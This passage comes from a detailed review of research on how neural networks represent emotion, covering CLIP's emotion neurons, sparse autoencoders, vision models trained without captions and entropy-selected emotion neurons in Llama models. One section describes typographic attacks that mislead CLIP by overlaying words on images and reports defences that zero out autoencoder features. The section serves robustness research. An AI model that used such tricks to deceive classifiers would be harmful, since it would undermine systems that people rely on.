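Other codes include neurons for objects or stereotypes. The code for "powerful" includes a lightning neuron, the one for "let down" includes a destruction neuron, and the one for "embarrassed" includes a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012. "Confident" includes a neuron for being overweight, and "pressured" includes one for Asian culture. The researchers regard these last two associations as spurious and worrying.

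The codes make the model look simpler than it is. The classifier selects neurons that distinguish one emotion word from the others, so it leaves out any neuron that contributes equally to all of them, however much that neuron matters. The researchers also removed neurons that respond to pairs of letters or words by hand. Because the codes come from captions rather than pictures, they indicate which image neurons would raise the score for "I feel jealous", but not whether photographs of jealous people activate the neurons for success and grumpiness.

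Because the formula is an approximation, Goh and colleagues checked it on the actual network. They gave the network a blank image, raised the activation of the top neuron in each code, and confirmed that the score for the corresponding emotion word went up. They tested only one neuron per code, and a rise for one word doesn't show whether the scores for other emotions rose too.

They then looked for structure across all the emotion words by factorising the weights, which approximates each word's weights as a mixture of a few shared patterns. With two patterns, they roughly recovered valence and arousal. With seven, the words fell into groups close to a familiar list (happy, surprised, sad, bad, disgusted, fearful and angry), except that an affection group replaced "disgusted". The affection group contained "valued" and "loving" but also "lonely" and "insignificant".

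The two-factor result resembles the axes that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it has no reported correlation with human ratings. It is also only partly visual, because every set of weights started as a caption vector. The layout may therefore come from the text network and remain after the vectors are converted into weights on image neurons. Calculating the layout from the neurons' activations on photographs would avoid this problem.

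### Written words that change a picture's classification

If a neuron responds to both an object and its written name, writing the name on something else might make CLIP misclassify it. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack. In one example, CLIP's top guess for a picture of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at 17.5 per cent. With the word "pizza" overlaid eight times, the top guess became "pizza", at 83.7 per cent, and "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5 per cent.

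To test this attack, they placed words at the same eight positions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often the intended class became the model's top guess. Before the attack, the model classified 74.2 per cent of pictures correctly.

| Text added | Intended class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
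| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The researchers found some attacks by trying out short class names. They found others, including those for waste containers, piggy banks and Siamese cats, by looking for neurons that responded to suitable text. The neuron for piggy banks also responds to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign. The second group of attacks is better evidence for shared neurons, because the researchers used what they knew about a neuron to predict a mistake. A model that only detected class names in the picture would not be expected to classify something as a piggy bank because "$$$" was written on it.

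Even so, a successful attack shows only that writing and objects influence the same decision. They could do so through different neurons, and later work suggests that they partly do. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) studied a CLIP model whose image network is a transformer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as accurately as possible from a few active features out of a large learned set. Theirs turned 768 activation values into 49,152 features.

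They selected the features that were more active when a picture had a misleading word on it, added others that pointed in similar directions, and set all 495 to zero. Accuracy on three collections of typographic attacks rose from 66 to 72, 63 to 67 and 54 to 79 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by only 0.7 percentage points. This suggests that writing has its effect at least partly through features that don't also represent pictured objects, since otherwise removing that effect should have damaged ordinary recognition much more. This fits the original study's finding that a handful of neurons responded to the form of writing, such as the ending "-ing", rather than to its meaning.

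These attacks involve objects. To run a similar test for emotions, one could write "furious" across a smiling face and see whether the caption "an angry person" becomes the best match, then repeat the test with the anger neuron held at zero.

### Later tests of CLIP's neurons

Holding a neuron at zero is harder to interpret in CLIP than it sounds. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, point out that many neurons encode the same concept, so others can make up for the one that is missing. They also worked on transformer versions of CLIP. In these, the image network divides a picture into patches and keeps a residual stream for each patch, plus one more that becomes the picture's vector. Attention heads carry information from the patches to that extra stream. A neuron's direct contribution to the picture's vector is negligible,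 so they calculated what it contributes through the later attention heads:

second-order effect = Σ (activation at a patch × attention to that patch × fixed vector)

The sum runs over all patches and all later heads. The fixed vector depends on the neuron and the head but not on the picture. This calculation leaves out any compensation by later neurons.

When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the activations of all the neurons in one layer with their averages, ImageNet accuracy fell to 52.3 per cent, but it fell to 29.6 per cent when they replaced only the second-order effects with their averages. The second intervention removed less but lowered accuracy more because the rest of the network could not adjust. An ordinary ablation of CLIP's happiness neuron might therefore change little even if the model normally relies on it.

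A typical neuron's second-order effect mattered for fewer than 2 per cent of pictures. It also pointed in roughly the same direction each time, so the researchers could describe it with a short list of phrases whose caption vectors add up to that direction. The lists often contained unrelated things. One neuron's list included stretch limousines, pinstriped suits and yachts, and the pictures where its effect was strongest included both cars and boats.

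They tested these descriptions by using them to make CLIP misclassify pictures. If a neuron links two unrelated concepts, adding one of them to a picture should make CLIP more likely to detect the other. For each pair of classes, they collected phrases that important neurons linked to the wrong class and had an image generator include them in pictures of the correct class. Out of 100 generated pictures of dogs, CLIP classified an average of 22.7 as deer, compared with 0.3 when the phrases came from random neurons. For four other pairs of classes, the average was between 5.3 and 8.0. So the links affect CLIP's classifications, though usually not by much.

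This evidence of neurons with several meanings seems at odds with the 76 per cent that Goh and colleagues judged interpretable, but the two studies used different networks and methods. The earlier study sampled the last convolutional layer of a different kind of network and relied on human judgement. The later one used ImageNet objects and several layers of a transformer, and its method always produces a list of phrases, even for a neuron with a single meaning. Goh and colleagues had also noticed odd combinations, including a neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. It is safest to apply the 76 per cent only to the one layer of the networks they studied, not to CLIP models in general. Neither figure measures how many emotion neurons have a second, unrelated meaning.

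If neurons mix concepts, the features of a sparse autoencoder may be better units to study. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, from 2025, found more units with a single meaning as the autoencoder grew larger. Joseph and colleagues compared features with CLIP's neurons by setting each one to a high value and recording which words CLIP then matched to the picture. From 192 neurons, a quarter of those in one layer, they could steer CLIP towards about 50 of 5,000 words. From about 12,000 features, also a quarter of the total, they could steer it towards about 550, so the advantage comes from having many more features. The neurons were also positions in the residual stream, where there was little reason to expect one concept per neuron.

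Other researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to the vectors that CLIP's two networks produce, to see whether a picture and its caption activate the same features. This differs from testing whether a photograph and a picture of a word do so, because captions go through the text network. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) scored each feature from 0 to 1 by the share of its activity that came from pictures rather than captions. In CLIP and three similar models, almost all the activity belonged to features with scores near 0 or 1. Yet many of the features pointed in directions that barely distinguish pictures from captions. The autoencoder keeps only the strongest features for each input, so a feature that is slightly but consistently stronger for pictures can appear to belong to pictures alone, even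 when its direction is nearly neutral.

So the split may come partly from the autoencoder. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that if well-aligned vectors have a split set of features, they also have an unsplit set that aligns pictures and captions better. But Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, found that some of the split is real. They trained one autoencoder on pictures and another on captions, then paired features that tended to be active for a picture and its caption. The two features for baseball had a cosine similarity of only 0.58, and the two for policemen 0.50. A single direction halfway between the baseball features would miss 21 per cent of the squared length of each, since (1 − 0.58) / 2 = 0.21. An autoencoder with enough features can reduce this error by keeping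 the two separate. The two results are compatible because sharing features improves alignment but makes reconstruction less accurate.

A change to CLIP's training can produce shared units directly. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) expanded the vectors from 768 to 55,296 numbers and applied ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. In their sparsest model, fewer than 0.5 per cent of the numbers were nonzero at a time, and average accuracy on a set of standard classification tests matched that of ordinary CLIP. Most units now responded to both pictures and captions. The units whose top words were "dog" and "cat" each responded to photographs, logos and written text. Shared units appeared within the first 1 per cent of training, although some later changed their meaning. One responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling, and then to the footballer David Beckham.

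Qin and colleagues caution that findings from their models do not carry over directly to ordinary CLIP. But their experiment supports the idea, already suspected because of the gates in the 2017 network, that a network's design affects whether a concept gets its own unit. All their models were trained to match images with captions, yet single units with a shared meaning became common only when the design favoured sparse, non-negative values.

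### Comparison with the sentiment neuron

The sentiment neuron is a single scale that runs from unfavourable reviews to favourable ones, and both ends carry information. CLIP has many emotion neurons, each for one category. Some also take negative values for opposite content, as the mental illness neuron does for pictures of sport and pets, but ReLU sets those values to zero. Later parts of the network therefore receive the strength of the mental illness signal but no information about how cheerful the picture is, so other neurons have to represent cheerfulness. The closest relative of the sentiment neuron that Goh and colleagues mention may be a "positivity" neuron, which is also one-sided and responds to pictures of the words "thank you" and "congratulations" in several languages.

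Representing emotion helps with both training objectives for similar reasons. A reviewer's attitude helps to predict the next character of a review, and a facial expression helps to pick the right caption, because a small change in expression can completely change what people write about a photograph. The objectives differ in how much detail they reward. Knowing that a reviewer is annoyed may be enough to predict "not recommend", whereas the right caption may depend on whether a face is frightened or bored. This could explain why the sentiment neuron's network had a single scale and CLIP had dozens of categories, but the explanations for both the similarity and the difference were proposed after the results were known. One piece of evidence suggests that matching pictures with captions is not itself essential. Goh and colleagues also examined an earlier version of CLIP trained to predict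 text, and its features seemed quite similar.

The sentiment neuron tracked a reviewer's attitude towards a product, while CLIP's emotion neurons mostly track what a picture contains, such as a face, a posture, a scene or a word. The difference is smaller for writing inside pictures, since text like "OMG!" usually expresses the reaction of whoever added it.

Both studies relied heavily on sparse linear classifiers. Radford and colleagues noticed the sentiment neuron because their classifier gave it so much weight. Goh and colleagues used a sparse classifier for their emotion codes, and another for ImageNet that used three neurons per class on average and had the right class among its top five guesses 56.4 per cent of the time. Because such classifiers favour a few strong neurons, emotion may be less concentrated in both networks than it looks. Donnelly and Roegiest could measure this difference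 for the sentiment neuron because they had its accuracy on its own for comparison. Goh and colleagues give no such figure for any emotion neuron, so their work doesn't show whether the happiness neuron holds most of CLIP's information about happiness or a small part of it.

The causal evidence is somewhat stronger for the sentiment neuron. Fixing its value changed the tone of whole generated reviews, so the effect had to persist as the model predicted each later character. The samples were few and had no control, but the test could have failed. Raising a CLIP neuron on a blank image is a weaker test, because the researchers chose each neuron for the large weight the formula gave it for the word in question, and only a few nearly linear steps separate the neuron from the score. A rise in the score confirms that the formula is a good approximation, but it is little evidence about whether CLIP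 uses the neuron on real photographs. The typographic attacks do involve real photographs and are much better measured than either test, but they change the picture rather than the neuron. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which changing a feature must change the behaviour associated with it. The sentiment neuron comes closer to meeting this standard than any of CLIP's emotion neurons.

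Treating CLIP as a second, visual case of the same phenomenon is also a problem, because captions supplied the training signal for its image network, even though that network never received them as input. Goh and colleagues suggest that the abstract neurons come from this training signal. Models of language readily learn abstract topics, and if the text network represents them, the image network has to develop visual counterparts to match it. On this account, CLIP's image network has a happiness neuron because people write about happiness. The emotion neurons would then be evidence that categories from language can shape a vision network, but would leave open whether a network trained only on pictures would develop such neurons.

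## Do vision models trained without any text develop emotion neurons?

Networks trained without captions can show whether pictures alone are enough to produce emotion neurons. Some learn from labelled pictures to identify the object in a photograph or the person in a portrait. Each label is an arbitrary number that carries no information about what a word means, but people still influence what the network learns by choosing the categories. Self-supervised networks learn without labels or human-chosen categories, for example by producing matching outputs for two different crops of the same photograph.

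Much of this research concerns the feeling a picture evokes in viewers, which can differ from the emotion it depicts. A photograph of a furious face depicts anger but may evoke fear.

### Units for pleasant and unpleasant pictures

In *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks Trained to Recognize Visual Objects*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024) studied VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to sort 1.2 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 object categories. They showed it greyscale versions of about 2,100 photographs from IAPS and NAPS, two collections that psychologists use to study emotion. They used viewers' existing ratings to divide the photographs into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant groups. They treated each filter as one neuron and averaged its response over the whole picture.

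A neuron's preference score for a category was its mean response to that category minus the average of its mean responses to the other two, divided by a measure of how much the responses varied. Suppose a neuron's mean response is 5 for unpleasant pictures, 3 for neutral ones and 2 for pleasant ones. Before the division, its scores are 2.5 for unpleasant, −0.5 for neutral and −2 for pleasant, so it counts as selective for unpleasant pictures. The three differences always add up to zero, so every neuron scores above zero for at least one category unless its three means are identical.

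Liu and colleagues therefore discarded the fifth of neurons with the weakest preferences, and kept only those that preferred the same category in both collections. This standard is still lenient, because about 21 per cent of neurons would pass (0.8 × 0.8 × ⅓) if preferences were random and equally common. More neurons passed than would be expected by chance in every layer, especially the deeper ones, but they are a large group of units with a statistical preference rather than a handful of units like CLIP's happiness neuron.

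To see whether these neurons mattered, the researchers replaced the network's final layer with one that they trained to detect a single category, such as unpleasant pictures, and left the other layers unchanged. They then either set the selective neurons in one layer to zero or strengthened them by multiplying their output. The table gives F1 scores for the layer where each intervention had the largest effect:

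| Collection | Category to detect | Network intact | Neurons strengthened | Neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Pleasant | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| IAPS | Neutral | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| IAPS | Unpleasant | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| NAPS | Pleasant | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| NAPS | Neutral | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| NAPS | Unpleasant | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

Zeroing the same number of random neurons changed almost nothing. The gains from strengthening are small and come from the best of many strengths the researchers tried.

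A classifier that called every IAPS picture unpleasant would score about 0.50, so a score of 0.13 probably means that the damaged network had almost stopped labelling pictures unpleasant, rather than that it was labelling them at random. That would happen if the ablation removed the evidence for one label while the final layer's threshold stayed the same. The random control ablated the same number of neurons but did not match the size of the disturbance, which accounted for much of the ablation effect in Khan and colleagues' language models. Because the final layer was new, the experiment shows that this layer relied on the selective neurons, but not that VGG-16 used them to recognise objects.

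In an untrained copy of VGG-16 with random weights, selectivity was low and did not increase with depth. From about the fifth layer onwards, the trained network had more neurons that preferred the same category in both collections. AlexNet, a simpler object-recognition network, gave similar results to the trained VGG-16. Learning to recognise objects therefore seems to produce neurons that carry information about pleasantness, without captions or emotion labels.

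### Units for facial expressions

The categories in that study were broad, and one of them, "neutral", is hardly an emotion. *Emerged human-like facial expression representation in a deep convolutional neural network* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022) looked for units that distinguish anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The main network, VGG-Face, was trained to identify 2,622 people from more than two million photographs. The study compared it with VGG-16, which has nearly the same design but was trained to recognise objects, and with a copy of VGG-Face with random weights.

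They showed each network 624 photographs of 104 people, each making all six expressions. They counted a unit as expression-selective if its response varied significantly with the expression (P ≤ 0.01) but not with the person. They then trained a classifier on the selective units and tested it on 4,800 real-life photographs of other people, where guessing would score 16.67 per cent:

| Network | Selective units, out of 100,352 | Accuracy on real-life faces | Correlation with people's errors |
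|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face, trained on faces | 1,259 | 29.56% | 0.27 |
| VGG-16, trained on objects | 835 | 23.33% | −0.002 |
| VGG-Face, untrained | 644 | 21.60% | 0.02 |

The counts are weak evidence, because up to about 1,000 of the 100,352 units could pass the P ≤ 0.01 threshold by chance. Untrained networks can also contain units that appear specialised. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* describes units selective for objects such as beds and chairs in an AlexNet with random weights. The classification results are better evidence, and they favour training on faces, although people scored 46.76 per cent on the same photographs. On posed photographs of new people, the classifier using VGG-Face's units scored 67.91 per cent, close to the human score of 73.47 per cent.

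The classifier using VGG-Face's units also made errors similar to people's. On the posed photographs, both confused fear with surprise and often mistook disgust for anger. When the researchers gradually morphed one expression into another, the classifier switched fairly abruptly between the two answers, as people do. With units from the other two networks, the change was closer to linear. Zhou and colleagues concluded that human-like perception of expressions requires experience with faces, whereas a network's design alone may be enough to capture the physical differences between expressions. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they tested their units only through classification and did not ablate or strengthen them.

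Networks trained to recognise people preserve information about their expressions, even though they could ignore it. *Challenging the Classical View* tests the idea that recognising a person requires separating the features that indicate identity from those that indicate expression, and that a network ends up representing both by separating them. If so, the two sets of features should become less aligned in successive layers, and they did. Networks trained to recognise expressions also developed representations of identity.

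### Networks trained on emotion labels

In *Emotion schemas are embedded in the human visual system*, Kragel, Reddan and colleagues (2019) modified AlexNet and trained it to sort pictures by emotion. The resulting model, EmoNet, could accurately distinguish 11 emotion categories, and in tests on more than 25,000 images and films its output predicted the category and valence of people's ratings. Its output units represent emotions because it was trained to classify them, so they are not evidence for or against such units developing by themselves.

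According to Liu and colleagues' account of the EmoNet work, a linear classifier could use the activity in the network's layers, especially the deeper ones, to tell emotions apart. This suggests that features useful for recognising objects also help to recognise emotions, but it doesn't show whether the information lies in single neurons.

EmoNet's output also predicted ratings of valence and arousal on another set of pictures. *Occipital-temporal cortical tuning to semantic and affective features of natural images* describes Kragel and colleagues' suggestion that such ratings may arise from more detailed emotion categories. A network trained only on valence shows how easily labels can produce a single scale, though it would not test that suggestion. In *Associative Emotional Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026), researchers attached a small module with one output unit to VGG-16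 and trained it to predict how pleasant people found photographs, from 1 to 9. At first the model rated striped patterns as neutral, at about 5. After the researchers paired two of the patterns with opposite kinds of emotional material, it rated those two differently. The output unit is a single scale, like the sentiment neuron, but the researchers built this one into the network.

### Predicting people's ratings from vision alone

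A network could contain a lot of information about emotion without having any emotion neurons. In *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) measured this information in 180 vision models. Most of their pictures came from OASIS, a set of 900 photographs that people had rated for valence, arousal and beauty. For each layer of each model, they trained a linear regression on all but one picture, used it to predict that picture's rating, and repeated this for every picture.

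Even a perfect model could not predict the random disagreements among raters. Conwell and colleagues therefore divided the variance that a model explained by the share that was predictable at all:

explainable variance explained = (correlation with the average ratings)² / (reliability of the average ratings)²

The 72 models trained to recognise ImageNet objects had an average correlation of 0.663 with people's valence ratings, which had a reliability of 0.992. On average, the models therefore explained about 45 per cent of the explainable variance in valence (0.663² / 0.992²), compared with 51 per cent for arousal and 57 per cent for beauty. The best model trained without captions explained 73 per cent, averaged across the ratings. For valence, though, the average model came closer to the group's ratings than only 17 per cent of individual people did.

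Training made a large difference, and none of the 72 models did worse than an untrained copy of itself on any rating. Category labels made little difference, as the 22 self-supervised models trained on ImageNet had an average correlation of 0.688 with the ratings, compared with 0.685 for the models trained with labels. A self-supervised network can learn features that predict how people feel about pictures of spiders or sunsets without being told which pictures contain them, though Conwell and colleagues point out that it may learn to separate such categories by itself.

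These results concern combinations of many units. When a layer was very large, the researchers also compressed it by randomly mixing its units before fitting the regression, so a good prediction cannot be traced to an emotion neuron. Research on emotion in self-supervised models has mostly measured this kind of prediction and has not yet established units like those reported by Liu or Zhou and their colleagues.

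### What captions add

The best CLIP model explained 87 per cent of the explainable variance, 14 percentage points more than the best model trained without captions. But it had also been trained on 400 million pictures, far more than ImageNet contains. Conwell and colleagues therefore used the SLIP models, which share the same designs and 15 million training pictures but differ in how they were trained. Some learned from the pictures alone, some by matching pictures with captions, and some by both.

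Learning only from captions worked slightly better than learning only from pictures in the small and large models (by 4 to 5 percentage points), but no better in the medium-sized one. Combining the two methods worked best at every size, and in the large model it explained 12 points more than captions alone. The largest of OpenAI's CLIP models beat the large combined model by another 12 points, even though both had learned from captions, which suggests that the choice and number of training pictures also matter.

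Captions could help by teaching a network more abstract concepts, or by describing how people feel about a picture, as some do. A caption such as "a beautiful sunset" is close to a beauty rating. Conwell and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations because OpenAI had not released CLIP's training data.

*Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of the information that predicts beauty ratings remains when a picture is put into words. The language model GPT-2 wrote a caption for each picture from CLIP's representation of it. CLIP's image network explained about 85 per cent of the explainable variance in the ratings. Passing its representation through GPT-2 added almost nothing, and GPT-2's representation of the caption alone explained 39 per cent. Better captions and a different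 language model raised this to about 60 per cent. The captions therefore left out much of what predicts the ratings, although a person trying to describe a picture's beauty might have preserved more of it.

### Smiles, colours and scenes

The main objection to calling these units emotion neurons is that they may respond to things that are merely correlated with an emotion. Unpleasant photographs contain more wounds and weapons, and pleasant ones contain more babies and beaches. A network that recognises these things could sort the photographs by pleasantness without representing anything more general.

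Simple visual features are unlikely to explain most of the results. Colour does correlate with feeling, and *The Visual Brain Is Tuned to Having Feelings About the World* describes a model, trained on nearly 8,000 emotional photographs, that predicts whether a picture feels positive from simple features such as the proportions of its colours. But colour cannot explain the preferences that Liu and colleagues found, because their photographs were greyscale. They also could not identify the emotion categories from GIST features, which summarise the coarse layout of a picture. In the large survey of vision models, the deepest layers predicted ratings best, and networks trained to recognise objects or scenes predicted them better than networks of the same design trained on tasks such as detecting edges.

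Objects are harder to rule out as an explanation. Liu and colleagues sorted their photographs by object as well as by emotion, and found that the neurons' responses varied more with emotion than with object. They call this analysis preliminary because there were few pictures of each kind of object, and they could not exclude the influence of faces or living things. A stronger test would keep the object the same and change the emotion, for instance by comparing a snarling dog with a playful one.

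CLIP's features can predict how a place makes people feel, even from photographs without faces. *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision–Language Representations of Built Environments* (Yonekura, Kohda and colleagues, 2026) used 1,544 photographs of rooms and buildings, excluding any that contained people or text. A regression on CLIP's features explained 86.5 per cent of the variance in valence ratings and 80.7 per cent in arousal ratings. This is only indirect evidence about vision models trained without text, because CLIP learned from captions.

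For faces, the most likely correlate is the shape of the features. When Zhou and colleagues turned their real-life photographs upside down, accuracy fell to near chance in all three networks. They argue that brightness, texture and edges can't explain the units' performance, because an upside-down face retains them. But a unit that detects the upward curve of a smile would also fail this test, because the curve would then point downward.

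A smile is one of the main signs by which people recognise happiness, so a smile detector does carry information about the emotion a face depicts. But it is not a happiness neuron in the sense used for CLIP, whose unit also responds to written words. A happiness neuron in that sense should respond to signs of happiness that look nothing alike, though it does not have to respond to happiness without any visible sign, which would be impossible.

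### Faces, scenes, drawings and words

None of these experiments found a unit that responds to an emotion in faces, scenes and drawings alike. Zhou and colleagues used only photographs of faces. Liu and colleagues used more varied photographs, but a neuron could pass their test by responding to the same few kinds of object in both collections.

In the survey of vision models, Conwell and colleagues partly tested whether information about feelings carries over from one kind of picture to another. They fitted regressions to the beauty ratings of one set of pictures and used them to predict the ratings of another. Regressions fitted to landscapes predicted the ratings of landscapes in the other collection with a correlation of 0.45 to 0.47, but those fitted to faces predicted the ratings of the varied pictures in OASIS with a correlation of only 0.055. The beauty of a face is not an emotion,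 so this is weak evidence about joy or fear, but it shows that features which predict one response to faces may be useless for other pictures.

CLIP can connect pictures with written words, and recent evidence suggests that a vision model can learn to do this without captions. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, studied DINOv3, a family of self-supervised models trained without captions or labels. They printed each of 1,561 words, names and invented words on 96 photographs. To isolate the effect of a word, they took the model's output for each photograph with the word on it and subtracted its output for the same photograph with a scrambled patch in place of the letters. They then averaged these differences over the photographs and subtracted the average for the whole vocabulary.

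In the two largest DINOv3 models, a country's capital was among the ten words closest to its name for 60 per cent of 60 countries, compared with 55 per cent in a CLIP model and at most 2 per cent in the older DINOv2 models. The two DINOv3 models did less well with synonyms, placing a word's synonym among its ten nearest neighbours in 6 and 10 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for CLIP and under 1 per cent for an untrained network. The directions for printed words also partly aligned with those for photographs of the things they named, as with the word "tiger" and pictures of tigers.

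These models were trained without captions, but their training pictures still exposed them to language through signs, packaging and other writing. They may have learned what words mean from the other words and objects that appear with them, much as CLIP learned from captions.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested words for things such as animals, foods and brands, not emotions. The same method could show whether the direction for "joy" points towards smiling faces in both photographs and drawings. But these directions span the model's whole output, so researchers would still have to check whether any single neuron links the word to those faces.

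## Do today's language models hold emotions in neurons or in directions?

Most language models are now transformers, and their design makes a concept less likely to have its own unit than it was in the 2017 network. For each token (a word or part of a word), a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. First, an attention block adds information from earlier tokens. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each token separately. It maps the stream to a larger set of neurons, applies a function like ReLU to each one, and adds a weighted sum of the results back to the stream. Researchers usually look for emotion neurons in the MLP blocks and for emotion vectors in the stream.

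### Preferred axes and superposition

Individual positions in the residual stream have no special role, because later blocks read the stream only through weighted sums. Suppose a two-number stream holds (1, 0) for positive text and (−1, 0) for negative text, and a later block reads it with the weights (1, 0). If we rotate the stream and all the weights that read from or write to it by 45 degrees, the positive vector and the reading weights both become (0.71, 0.71), and the block still reads 1. Apart from some details of how each layer rescales its input, the rotated model makes the same predictions as the original, even though sentiment is now spread over two positions instead of one.

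The neurons in an MLP block have preferred axes because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, much as the gates of the 2017 network acted on each unit separately. Rotating the activations before ReLU therefore gives a different result from rotating them afterward. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating (1, −1) first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged.

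Even with preferred axes, a model may need to represent many more concepts than it has neurons. It can do so if concepts share neurons, which researchers call superposition. Here two neurons represent three concepts, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

| Subject of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for joy | Reading for football | Reading for tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
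| Football | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Tax | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Football and tax | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a later ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, each concept's reading is correct when that concept occurs alone. When football and tax occur together, each reading is at half strength. Neuron 2's activation rises for football and falls for tax, so the neuron is polysemantic even though the model can distinguish the two subjects.

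Superposition works best for concepts that rarely occur together. Nearly every product review expresses an opinion, so sentiment would constantly interfere with any concept that shared its unit. This may help explain why sentiment had a dominant unit in the 2017 network. Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, as many as the 2017 network had units, but it learned from text on far more subjects. It also has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 MLP blocks, or 458,752 in all.

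### Neurons that favour one emotion

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, set out to extend the idea of the sentiment neuron to Llama-3.1-8B and its larger relative, Llama-3.1-70B. They used about 294,000 short dialogues that another language model had written to convey anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise. For each MLP neuron, they measured how often it was active in the dialogues for each emotion, and divided the six rates by their sum to get six shares. They then calculated

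entropy = −(share₁ × log share₁ + … + share₆ × log share₆)

Suppose a neuron is active on 6 per cent of the tokens in angry dialogues and on 1 per cent in each of the other five groups. Its shares are 0.55 for anger and 0.09 for each other emotion, and its entropy is 1.42. A neuron equally active in all six groups would score 1.79, and one active for a single emotion would score 0. Lee and colleagues selected the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy.

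This rule would select 1 per cent of the neurons in any network, even an untrained one, so the number selected is not evidence that a model has emotion neurons. The score also ignores how often a neuron is active overall, so a neuron with rates of 0.06 and 0.01 per cent would get the same entropy as the one above.

In the 8B model, the groups ranged from 1,070 neurons for surprise to 1,882 for anger. The six groups total 9,069 neurons, but 1 per cent of the model's MLP neurons is only about 4,600, so the average selected neuron seems to have belonged to two groups. Anger and disgust overlapped most, at 48 per cent, while happiness overlapped with either of them by only 4 to 8 per cent. The neurons therefore seem to distinguish pleasant from unpleasant emotions better than they distinguish unpleasant emotions from each other. Most overlaps were smaller in the 70B model.

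Lee and colleagues tested whether the neurons mattered by masking each group and asking the model to label dialogues with one of the six emotions. The effects varied greatly by emotion and model. In the 8B model, masking the disgust neurons cut accuracy on disgusted dialogues from 96.11 to 37.22 per cent. Masking the happiness neurons barely affected accuracy on happiness, and masking the anger neurons slightly raised accuracy on anger. In the 70B model, masking the disgust neurons had almost no effect on accuracy on disgust, but masking the surprise neurons cut accuracy on surprise from 93.17 to 73.83 per cent.

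Lee and colleagues suggest that when masking has no effect, other neurons are compensating. This is plausible, since Gandelsman and colleagues found such compensation in CLIP, but masking would also have no effect if the masked neurons had never mattered. The large drop in accuracy for disgust is also ambiguous. Accuracy on disgusted dialogues is how often the model answers "disgust", so masking could lower it by making the model more likely to choose a similar label, such as anger.

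### When masking improves accuracy

*Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* reports a similar experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers again selected the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy, but used DailyDialog, an existing collection of everyday conversations. They compared three ways of masking the neurons for each emotion, with these changes in accuracy (%):

| Emotion | Set to zero | Set to the average of other neurons | Adaptive masking |
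|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | +5.46 | +6.79 | −9.25 |
| Sadness | +4.32 | −1.13 | −8.63 |
| Anger | +7.92 | +5.84 | −10.14 |
| Fear | +1.22 | +5.37 | −7.85 |
| Surprise | −2.85 | −3.59 | −11.42 |
| Disgust | +3.47 | +5.62 | −14.26 |

Setting the neurons to zero improved accuracy for every emotion except surprise. Accuracy for disgust rose by 3.47, whereas Lee and colleagues found that it fell by 59 percentage points in the same model.

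The researchers suspected compensation here too, and designed adaptive masking to avoid it. They chose the neurons whose average activation differed most between the target emotion and other text, then weakened them without switching them off. If accuracy did not fall, they changed the selection threshold and weakened the neurons further. They made these adjustments on a separate set of examples, so the falls on the test set are not simply a product of tuning. The falls also appeared in a second collection of dialogues, where they ranged from 6.37 to 12.39.

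But a procedure that increases the damage until accuracy falls can't show that these neurons are special, because it might eventually lower accuracy with other neurons too, and the researchers did not try it on random ones. Another experiment also casts doubt on how specific the neurons are. When the researchers added the typical activations of hyperbole neurons to the emotion neurons, the model became better at recognising all six emotions.

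### A small circuit for expressing emotion

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* selected neurons by what they add to an emotion direction rather than by how often they are active. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with 28 layers, 480 descriptions of everyday events and told it to reply to each in six different emotions. A prompt might ask for an angry reply to a successful product launch, so the emotion the model expresses may differ from the one the event would normally cause. The researchers found the emotion directions by comparing the model's activations just before its six replies to the same event.

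Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Its contribution to an emotion is therefore

contribution = activation × (the neuron's output vector · emotion direction)

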